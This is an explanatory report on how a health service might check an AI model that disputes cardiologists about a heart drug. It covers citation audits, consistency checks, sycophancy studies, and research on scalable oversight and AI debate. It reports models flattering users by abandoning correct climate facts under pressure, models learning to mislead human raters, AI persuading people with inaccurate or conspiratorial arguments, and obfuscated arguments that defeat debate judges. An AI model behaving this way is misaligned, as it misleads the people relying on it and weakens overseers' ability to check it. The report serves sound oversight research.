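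The health service can copy this method by opening a new session for each claim and giving the model only the claim and its full source. About one wrong claim in eight went undetected in the larger test, so a person should still read the source passages for the key claims.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, has useful labels for the results: supported, partial, contradicted and insufficient material. If the service can't obtain a trial report, the label is "insufficient material", because failing to do so does not contradict the claim. "Partial" would fit a claim about all patients that cites a trial of men only.

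Human authors make these errors too. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 references to earlier work in medical papers. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source, with no improvement over time. At the 16.9% rate, a report with 40 sourced claims would have about seven errors. The service should therefore expect some errors in the model's report and put the cardiologists' guideline through the same audit.

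### Judging how much weight a source can bear

A claim can match its source exactly even when that source is a poor one, such as a press release. AI could help rate sources, but it seems to need guidance from experts. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) worked with experts to write standards for the sources that AI models cite in answers about the news. They built an AI judge to apply these standards and compared it with two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, that had to write their own standards.

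Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The guided judge's ranking of sources had a rank correlation of .76 with the experts' ranking, compared with .59 for Codex and .27 for Claude Code. The gap was wider for spotting bad sources. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the guided judge scored .79, Codex .30 and Claude Code .03.

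The guided judge had an advantage, because its developers had tuned it to match experts who applied the same standards. The test also covered only about 150 citations. When scoring the sourcing of whole answers, even the guided judge had a correlation of only .37 with the experts. It rated sources by type, such as scholarly or commercial, so it would not detect that half the patients in a trial were sicker than the rest. Goldfarb and colleagues also acknowledge that expert consensus is not the same as objective truth. This matters when a model disagrees with the experts, because a judge that reproduces their view of good sources will also reproduce their blind spots. The health service could use such a judge to filter out obviously bad sources, but not to decide between the model and the cardiologists.

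Medical reviewers rate a trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design distorted the result. AI models can produce these ratings too. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement with human reviewers does not show whether a rating has any basis in the source document. The service should ask for a passage from the trial report that supports each rating, as it does for any other claim.

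### Rerunning the calculations

A number cited from a source may appear there but describe something else. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numerical claims by hand in papers where AI agents reported their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A simple search for the number would have missed 87% to 95% of these misattributions. For the heart drug, the service has to confirm that a death count comes from the right trial, patient group and follow-up period.

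Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that checks whether the words around a number match its supposed source. People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it certified only 23% of the claims, and people could trace most of the others too. If the service can't trace a number, it should ask the model for more detail before treating the number as false.

Once the figures are in place, a statistician can repeat the analysis. These invented results fit the guideline's estimate of the drug's benefit:

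| Trials | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Largest trial | 420 of 4,000 (105 per 1,000) | 321 of 4,000 (80 per 1,000) |
| Other five combined | 80 of 1,000 | 79 of 1,000 |
| All six | 500 of 5,000 (100 per 1,000) | 400 of 5,000 (80 per 1,000) |

The model is right that nearly the whole benefit comes from one trial. Without that trial, the difference shrinks from 20 deaths per 1,000 to 1 per 1,000. But the other five trials are small, and the margin of error on their combined result is about 24 deaths per 1,000, so they are compatible with both no benefit and the full benefit the cardiologists believe in. The model's numbers are all correct, but its conclusion that the drug prevents no deaths doesn't follow from them.

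### Searching for what the model left out

AI models miss many relevant studies. For *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) took 20 medical questions from new reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for thorough literature searches. They asked three chatbots for the original studies on each question and collected 720 answers. On average, an answer included 39% of the studies in the matching Cochrane review. ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) found 63%, Claude Sonnet 5 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 17%. The chatbots were more likely to find larger studies. Each doubling of a study's size raised by 50% the odds that at least one answer would include it.

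Liu and colleagues tested ordinary chat, but deep research modes might find more. Specialised systems have had mixed results. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an agent that combines the results of many studies. The agent found five of the seven studies in a human-made analysis, or six after a correction. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests whether research agents find the papers that experts cite. The best agent found 21% of them, and newer agents found at most 25%.

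Asking several models several times finds more studies, but all 720 answers together included only 74% of the Cochrane studies. The service should also have a librarian search the literature and the trial registers, which can reveal unpublished trials. A second AI model asked to attack the argument may find more studies.

A single missing trial could change the result even if every citation in the model's report is accurate. Suppose the model overlooked a trial in which 80 of 1,000 untreated patients died, compared with 55 of 1,000 treated patients. Adding it to the five small trials raises the treatment's apparent benefit from 1 life saved per 1,000 patients to 13.

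Such omissions need not be deliberate. In the published lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, the speaker describes giving talks on the genetics of children's language disorders that cited three studies with similar results. For a year or two, the speaker left out a fourth study with very different results, despite knowing it well and having collaborated with its authors.

### How many claims to check

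The service may not have time to trace all 40 sourced claims in the model's report. Suppose four of them are wrong, and it checks ten at random. The chance that a given wrong claim is outside the sample is 30/40. If it is, the chance that the next one is also outside is 29/39, and so on. The chance of missing all four is:

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

If four of a report's 40 claims are wrong, a random check of ten claims would find no error about 30% of the time. Checking 20 claims lowers that chance to about 5%. Finding no errors in a sample of ten is weak evidence that the report is sound, since it would happen about 5% of the time even if nine of the 40 claims were wrong.

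Random checks are much worse at finding one particular error. If a single key claim is false, a random check of ten of the 40 claims misses it three times in four, and a check of 20 misses it half the time. The service should therefore check all six key claims and a random sample of 14 from the other 34, which keeps the total at 20. If all four errors are among those 34, the chance of missing every one is about 10%.

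The calculation assumes that whoever checks a wrong claim always notices the error, which is optimistic. The service should draw the sample itself, after the model has finished its report. When a check finds an error, the service should check every other claim that relies on the same source or method.

### When every citation is accurate

Good citations do not guarantee a correct answer. Agnoli and colleagues also graded the AI Overviews against criteria written by doctors and found that an answer's accuracy was unrelated to how well its sources supported its statements.

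An author can reach a wrong conclusion by citing only some of the evidence. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* examines four trials of fat-controlled diets for people with heart disease, only one of which supported the diets. Of 62 reviews published between 1969 and 1984, 27 cited just one of the trials, and only nine cited all four. The supportive trial received 57 citations, nearly as many as the other three combined. A reader could have traced every citation in a review that mentioned only this trial and found them all accurate.

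Counting papers is misleading too, especially after experts have changed their minds. Doctors opened blocked heart arteries with small tubes called stents in many patients with stable chest pain until the COURAGE trial challenged the practice. According to Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic*, a search in the years just after the trial would have found more papers in favour of stents than against. Even citations of a correction can spread the original error. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined 613 articles that cited one of three papers exposing a scientific myth. Of these, 468 repeated the myth as true and 40 opposed it.

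A large literature may also rest on very little evidence. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* discusses an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Fifty-one follow-up studies cited one another heavily, while a paper that questioned the operation received only two citations. The 51 studies therefore do not amount to 51 independent opinions.

An AI that disagrees with experts may have correctly picked up on new evidence, in which case most papers will still contradict it. It may also be repeating a consensus that the experts have since abandoned. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested models on questions where official guidance had changed, such as whether most people need beta-blockers after a heart attack that leaves the heart pumping normally. GPT-5.5 answered nearly all the questions correctly on its own. After it was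 shown one outdated document, it got wrong 74 of the 83 medical questions it had previously answered correctly.

Giving two large open models the relevant dates helped only a little. When Ahmed and colleagues told the models when the old evidence had stopped applying, they switched to the current answer in at least 47 of 50 cases. The health service should therefore record whether each source still applies, as well as when it was published. It should also look for small revisions as well as complete reversals. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) reports that models kept outdated advice in 10.7% of cases where the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, compared with 3.0% where the guidance had only gained something new.

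Some judgements can't be traced to any single source. The last key claim about the heart drug is that the untreated patients in the largest trial died more often because they were sicker. The trial report shows how much sicker they were, and a statistician can use death rates from other studies to estimate how many extra deaths that would cause. If the estimate is about 25 per 1,000, it explains the whole gap, but if it is 10, more than half of the gap remains unexplained. The estimate depends on which differences in health the statistician adjusts for, and competent statisticians may choose differently. The service can have the model list its estimate and assumptions as separate claims, but it won't find a passage that shows they are right.

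## Testing for consistency when the answer is unknown

A checker can sometimes show that a model has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. Suppose the model puts the chance that the heart drug prevents deaths at 10%, and in a separate session puts the chance that it prevents none at 60%. Exactly one of the two is true, so the chances should add up to 100%. Even a checker who knows no cardiology can tell that at least one of the numbers is wrong. The same approach works for judgements that no source can settle, such as how much of the gap in deaths comes from the untreated patients' poorer health.

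### Rules that correct answers must obey

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) sets out the general method. The checker picks a rule that correct answers to a set of related questions must obey, asks the model those questions, and looks for answers that break the rule. For example, a team must get through the group stage to win the football World Cup, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A lower figure would show that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but not which.

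They first tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If no pawns are left and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Swapping White's and Black's situations, a check that can be used in any position, changed the rating by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases.

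A very strong player can therefore make rare, severe errors that a novice could spot. Random testing is an inefficient way to find them. Fluri and colleagues had a program search for positions likely to cause errors, and it found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling did. Someone checking an AI's dissent should likewise concentrate on the parts that look weakest.

The language models of 2023 did much worse when they forecast future events. The table shows how often their answers strongly violated four rules.

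| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A total that can only grow, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, never falls in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

For the first two rules, a strong violation was a gap of more than 20 percentage points. The last rule, Bayes' rule, had a stricter threshold of 4 points, so its violation rates are not directly comparable with the others. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test.

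Legal decisions have no agreed correct answers, but some pairs of decisions are plainly inconsistent. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. A separate model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact seldom changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

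### Whether consistent models are more accurate

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) restates the classical result that anyone whose probabilities break the axioms of probability can be sold a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket on either party that pays $1 if it wins. A trader who sells the forecaster both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

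Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used guaranteed profits of this kind to score models on ten rules, then compared the scores with the models' accuracy on questions whose outcomes were known. For the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), inconsistency had a correlation with forecasting error of 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions made from news articles.

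Other rules were much less informative. For the rule about opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where more consistent models tended to be worse forecasters. Paleka and colleagues tested only a few models, and part of any correlation may arise because more capable models are better at both consistency and forecasting.

They also tried to improve a forecaster by adjusting its probabilities to fit some of the rules. It became more consistent on those rules, but not reliably more consistent on the others or more accurate. A forecaster that knows nothing and answers 50% to every question still passes seven of the ten checks, including those for opposites and rewording.

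Newer models still vary in how consistent they are. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on made-up material, so that they couldn't answer from memory. Two were consistent to within about 2 percentage points on average, while three had persistent inconsistencies that random effects of wording did not explain. Models that reasoned at greater length were no more consistent, so a checker can't assume that a long chain of reasoning has removed the contradictions.

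### Five checks for a dissent

A checker can apply the method to almost any dissent that comes with a probability. The table uses an invented example in which an AI forecasts that flu admissions will peak in January, while epidemiologists expect the peak in March.

| Check | Questions to ask | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Will admissions peak in January?" and "Is January the month in which most flu patients will enter hospital?" | The same probability |
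| Negation | "Will the peak come in January?" and "Will the peak come in some other month?" | The two add up to 100% |
| Full set of outcomes | The chance of a peak in each month of the year | All twelve add up to 100% |
| Implications | "Will the peak come in January?" and "Will the peak come before March?" | The second is at least as high as the first |
| Different users | The same question from an epidemiologist and from someone who distrusts epidemiologists | The same probability |

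Each question needs its own session, because a model that can see its earlier answer can match it. The checker should ask each question several times and compare the medians to reduce the effect of random variation. It also helps to decide in advance how large a gap counts as a failure. Paleka and colleagues set their threshold at the equivalent of giving an event a 50% probability and its opposite 60%.

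A person should read the reworded questions before using them, because different answers can both be correct if the meaning has changed even slightly. In the flu example, "most flu patients" would have to mean more patients than in any other month, not more than half of the year's total.

### Answers that change with the listener

Language models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, which is called sycophancy. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a study of how this affects answers about climate science. The researchers took questions that 15 models had answered correctly and challenged the answers, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and presenting fabricated evidence. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), every model abandoned correct answers under pressure, and some even denied that carbon dioxide is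 the main cause of global warming.

The models had the relevant knowledge. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, puts their accuracy on established climate facts at 88% to 96%, depending on the test, but it fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under pressure. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that about eight in ten of the concessions came at the first sign of disagreement, before the user had offered any evidence against the correct answer.

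These users were pushing the models away from expert consensus. Someone who already distrusts the heart drug could do the same without meaning to, and then mistake the model's agreement for an independent finding. The health service should look at the conversation that produced the dissent, and ask the question again in a new session without hinting at what the user believes.

Pressure can also make a model withdraw a correct dissent, so if it backs down when a cardiologist objects, that does not show the cardiologist is right. A better test is to object in two separate sessions, giving no reason in one and citing a relevant trial the model had missed in the other. The model should keep its answer when given no reason and reconsider it when shown the trial.

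A user's background can affect a chatbot's answer even when the user makes no argument. In 2025 the campaign group Global Witness asked chatbots about climate while posing as two invented users. In the introductions reprinted in The Nerve, one user liked scientists and thought Covid-19 was real, while the other disliked scientists and thought vaccines were dangerous. Both asked whom they could trust to tell the truth about climate. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, Grok recommended climate scientists and journalists to the first user and climate conspiracists to the second. Meta AI gave both users very similar messages about climate, so the effect varies between models.

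Some differences between answers are reasonable. A model may explain the heart drug more simply to a patient than to a cardiologist, and a patient with kidney disease may need different advice. But the number of deaths the drug prevents in a given group of patients does not depend on who is asking. If the model's estimate of that number changes with the asker, its disagreement with the experts is weak evidence about the drug.

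Accuracy can also depend on the language of the question. In the UNESCO study, it averaged 88.6% in English but 78.3% in Swahili. Translating a question is a demanding way to reword it, but a worse answer in a language with less online text may reflect the AI's poorer knowledge of that language and be little evidence about the original answer.

### What agreement between models shows

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a checker should be cautious about putting more confidence in a dissent because several companies' models reach it. For the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

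The AI reviewers did well individually. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human had. But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. The AI reviewers had shared instructions, which may explain part of the difference, but the three models came from different companies.

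Overlap alone doesn't show that a criticism is right. The models may have noticed the same real problem, or they may share a mistaken standard for what matters. The scientists identified weaknesses that the AI reviewers shared and human reviewers did not, such as exaggerating minor issues and poorly understanding a subfield's methods.

Disagreeing with people doesn't prove an AI wrong either, because people disagree with each other. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

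If three models all rate the imbalance in the heart drug's largest trial as decisive, they may be applying the same standard. Their agreement makes a random error less likely, but a checker should not count it as three independent opinions.

### Making use of limited human knowledge

Disagreement between models is often more informative than agreement. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) starts from the fact that two experts who give different answers on a test can't both be entirely right, while two who agree on everything could have any score from zero to full marks.

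The number of disagreements between two models limits how accurate both can be. Suppose two models label the 40 sourced claims in the heart drug report true or false, and disagree on ten. On each of those ten claims, exactly one model is wrong. Together they have made at least ten errors, so at least one of them has made five or more and is right on at most 35 of the 40 claims, or 87.5%. If the health service had required 90% accuracy from both, it would know, without checking any claims, that at least one had failed.

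Corrada-Emmanuel extends this to tests with more than two possible answers. In one example, GPT-4 compared 25 pairs of AI answers and called three of them ties. If eight pairs were really ties, GPT-4 recognised at most three of the eight, which would set off an alarm for accuracy below 50% on any type of answer. The checker needs some idea of how many pairs are ties, but doesn't need to know which ones.

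Specialists can also help when none of them knows the full answer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who can't identify a patient's disease but can say it isn't cardiovascular. They show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such answers. Each multiple-choice question goes to one specialist, chosen at random, who says only whether the option in their own field is correct.

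Take questions with K options, and let q be the share of ruled-out options that the model avoided choosing. A model that is wrong has picked one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. The model therefore gets caught in one out of every K − 1 of its errors, on average. If its accuracy is A, then 1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), which rearranges to:

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

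With four possible diagnoses, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. But at that accuracy, the checker needs about 386 ruled-out options to get an estimate as precise as 100 full answers would give.

This method estimates how often a model is right across many questions. It can't confirm a particular dissent, and it depends on the specialists being right about what they rule out. If cardiologists wrongly reject the claim that the heart drug does nothing, the method will count the model's correct answer as an error. It works better on questions that draw on several fields than on questions where a whole field may be mistaken.

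Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, ask even less of people. Other AI models try to find a specific error in an answer, such as a step that doesn't follow or a counterexample to a claim. People judge only the alleged error, and only when AI judges disagree about it. An answer is accepted unless someone proves an error in it, or shows that it is too obscure to verify, within a set limit on effort. Marro and colleagues used this method to rank eight models in mathematics, and the rankings correlated well with those from ordinary benchmarks.

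They state that an answer that survives scrutiny may still be wrong. Stronger critics or a larger budget might expose an error. The method also works only for errors that someone can demonstrate from a short extract. An algebraic slip in the heart drug analysis would qualify, but a doubtful choice about which differences in health to adjust for might not.

### Three checks on the heart drug

The health service can start by testing negation. It asks the AI for the chance that the drug reduces deaths within five years and, in separate sessions, for the chance that it does not. Suppose the median answers are 10% and 88%. They add up to 98%, which is close enough to 100% to pass.

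Next, it can test whether the model's conclusion fits its own reasons. Let H be the claim that the drug reduces deaths, and let B be the claim that the untreated patients' poorer health explains the whole gap in the largest trial. Any consistent set of probabilities must satisfy:

P(H) = P(H given B) × P(B) + P(H given not B) × P(not B)

Suppose the model puts B at 60%, and gives H a 10% chance if B is true and an 80% chance if B is false. The formula gives 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.38, but the model had put H at 10%. It doubts the drug much more than its stated reasons support. The service should send the analysis back and ask which of the four numbers is wrong, then check the new answer in a fresh session, since the model can easily change a number just to make the sum work.

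For the last check, the service asks the model the same question while posing as three users: one who gives no background, one who helped write the guideline and one who distrusts drug companies. If the model's estimates of the chance that the drug works are 10%, 55% and 5%, its answer depends heavily on its audience, and the service should give the dissent little weight until a version of the question produces stable answers.

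If the model's answers are inconsistent, at least one of them must be wrong, but passing all three checks does not show that any of them is right. A model that has missed an important trial can give every user the same wrong estimate, with probabilities that add up correctly.

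## Having AI systems argue both sides

A model can give consistent answers and defend them well even when they are wrong. If the health service's staff find the model's case against the heart drug convincing, they have learned that the model writes well, but not much about the drug. They could learn more by having a second AI argue for the drug.

### Persuasion without accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on people's ratings makes its answers more accurate or only more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After training, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose. In one setting,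 people accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after.

Those results are doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the code. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The program that stood in for human raters during training never received the stories. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers.

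When the researchers put the faults back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. This suggests that training on approval improves accuracy only if the approver can see the evidence. Someone who rates a drug review without reading the trials is in much the same position as the program that never saw the stories.

Larger studies have measured persuasion directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The models were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence, but this also made them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. The number of claims mattered more than whether they were true. The false claims probably weren't what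 persuaded people, because telling a model to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive.

AI can now also out-argue very skilled people in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. Coaching the debaters didn't close the gap, but coached debaters did as well as an AI limited to human length and speed.

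In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk to a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it, and the gap between these two effects could be due to chance. People also rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger, although nearly all the theories were false. In a later experiment, telling the standard model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise to 4.6 points and left the fall at 11.0.

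In a second conversation, an AI then rebutted the false claims to the people whose belief had risen during the first. Their belief dropped to 5.8 points below where it had started. They also learned that the first AI had misled them, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the result suggests that hearing the other side can undo the effect of a persuasive falsehood.

### How debate works

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight, a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. That system argues for the wrong answer half the time.

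A debate usually lasts a few rounds, and in each round the debaters respond to each other in writing. The judge chooses an answer before the debate and again after it, so researchers can see whether the debate helped.

The method assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Any argument for a false claim contains at least one false premise or faulty step. The opponent has to find only one such flaw, and the judge has to assess only that one. If the debater defending the claim supports the flawed part with another false claim, the opponent can attack that too, until they are disagreeing about something the judge can check, such as a number in a table. The opponent also has a reason to look for evidence that the other debater left out.

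Debate can fail when one side makes an obfuscated argument, the researchers' term for an argument so long that nobody can find the fault in it. Suppose a debater defends a false conclusion with 50 steps that all look sound. The opponent may have good evidence that the conclusion is false and still be unable to identify the wrong step. A judge who insists on seeing a specific error will side with the first debater. Questioning that debater may not help, because it may not be able to find the error either.

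Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each of them a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it considers wrong, and the two repeat the procedure on that claim. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 50 steps a 98% chance of being right. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is:

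0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The estimator can therefore doubt the conclusion without finding the error. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular probability is too low, which is hard if it doesn't know which steps are sound. The proof that this favours honest debaters assumes that small errors in the probabilities don't change the verdict much, but they can when the argument has many steps. If the estimator had given each step 99% instead of 98%, the result would have been about 0.61.

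### When debate has helped judges

The first experiments had mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a story. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. In 2024, Khan and colleagues extended this result to weaker AI models judging stronger ones. But the same year, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

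Debaters also need to know something the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But oversight can fail more often when the gap is larger. In a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, cited by Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of four oversight games at a fixed gap in skill, though all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

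Debate should therefore help most with the parts of the heart drug dispute that depend on what the trial reports contain, because the debaters can quote a table and the judge can look it up. It is less promising for deciding how to adjust for differences in patients' health, where everyone can see the same table but it is hard to judge what follows from it.

### Debates about Covid-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people who already held strong views. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. These judges assessed specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the consultant and both debaters, and could cite sources the judges couldn't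 see. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements across 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges' beliefs | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. About half of that difference came from debate improving their accuracy, and the other half from consultancy reducing it. Among sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could be chance.

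A single AI often talked people out of a correct answer. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the AI consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of these judges ended with the right answer. When the judge started out wrong and the consultant argued for the right answer, 75% switched to it. A checker who changes their mind after talking to one model can't tell whether it corrected them or misled them.

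The comparison may make debate look more effective than it is, because the debate judges were a stronger group and had more practice. Rahman and colleagues chose them from people who had already done the consultancy sessions, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

### Debates about unfamiliar discoveries

Carro and colleagues avoided that problem by giving each person only one task. Their experiments involved 507 people and covered ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

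Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy it fell from 51% to 49%, which could easily be chance. The debate judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of their gain may be a return towards 50%. Their final accuracy is also modest for a choice between two answers.

Groups did better when their members voted. When each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With simple voting, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. When people were at least 75% confident, 74% of their judgements were right, compared with 61% overall.

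AI judges had mixed results. When Carro and colleagues gave them no starting beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. These models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so debate could lower some models' accuracy much more than it could raise it. A health service that wants to automate the judging should first test its chosen model on questions with known answers.

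### Resolving a disagreement together

Debaters have to defend their side even after they have seen that it is wrong. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let them switch sides. In their method, disagreement resolution, each model gives an answer and an argument, then looks for the crux, the premise or step that causes the disagreement. It states its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other model's. The exchange ends when the models agree or after five turns, and a judge then picks an answer.

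Jiang and colleagues compared disagreement resolution with debate on 620 expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were weaker AI models, which got about 20% right by themselves. They got 62.1% right with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. On these questions, debate did worse than showing the judges two separate arguments with no exchange between the models, which gave 57.0%.

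The judges contributed little to the 62.1%. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Always choosing the more accurate model of each pair would have given 64.6%. The method also assumes that both models are honest, and two honest models can still persuade each other of a wrong answer. The health service should therefore use disagreement resolution to find the crux, and check the crux itself instead of accepting the models' agreed answer.

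### The right answers were all mainstream

None of these experiments tested a case in which the experts were wrong and the side disagreeing with them was right. Rahman and colleagues took their right answers from a dataset that relies on journal articles. Carro and colleagues took theirs from reliable sources such as NASA, so a judge was right to believe that astronomers have produced an image of a black hole. Jiang and colleagues used the answer keys of expert-level benchmarks. The earlier experiments with stories did not involve expert consensus, because the right answer was whatever the story supported.

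A judge who always sided with the scientific establishment would have done extremely well on the Covid-19 claims and the discoveries, but would reject every correct dissent. The experiments therefore show that debate can lead people towards the consensus. That is useful when the AI is wrong and the cardiologists are right, but the experiments don't show that people would recognise when the AI is right and the cardiologists are wrong.

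They may find it harder, because in these experiments the debater defending the truth also had most of the published literature on its side. A debater defending a correct dissent has to explain why most of the literature is wrong, while its opponent can cite dozens of genuine papers.

Carro and colleagues also found that a correct minority can switch to the majority's wrong answer. They had panels of AI judges discuss a debate and then answer again. In panels of three copies of one model, judges who were right but outnumbered switched to the wrong answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong and outnumbered switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, the pattern reversed: right but outnumbered judges switched 18.7% of the time, and wrong and outnumbered judges 25.8%. This difference between the two kinds of panel could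 be due to chance in panels of three, but it was clear in panels of seven.

### An experiment with correct dissents

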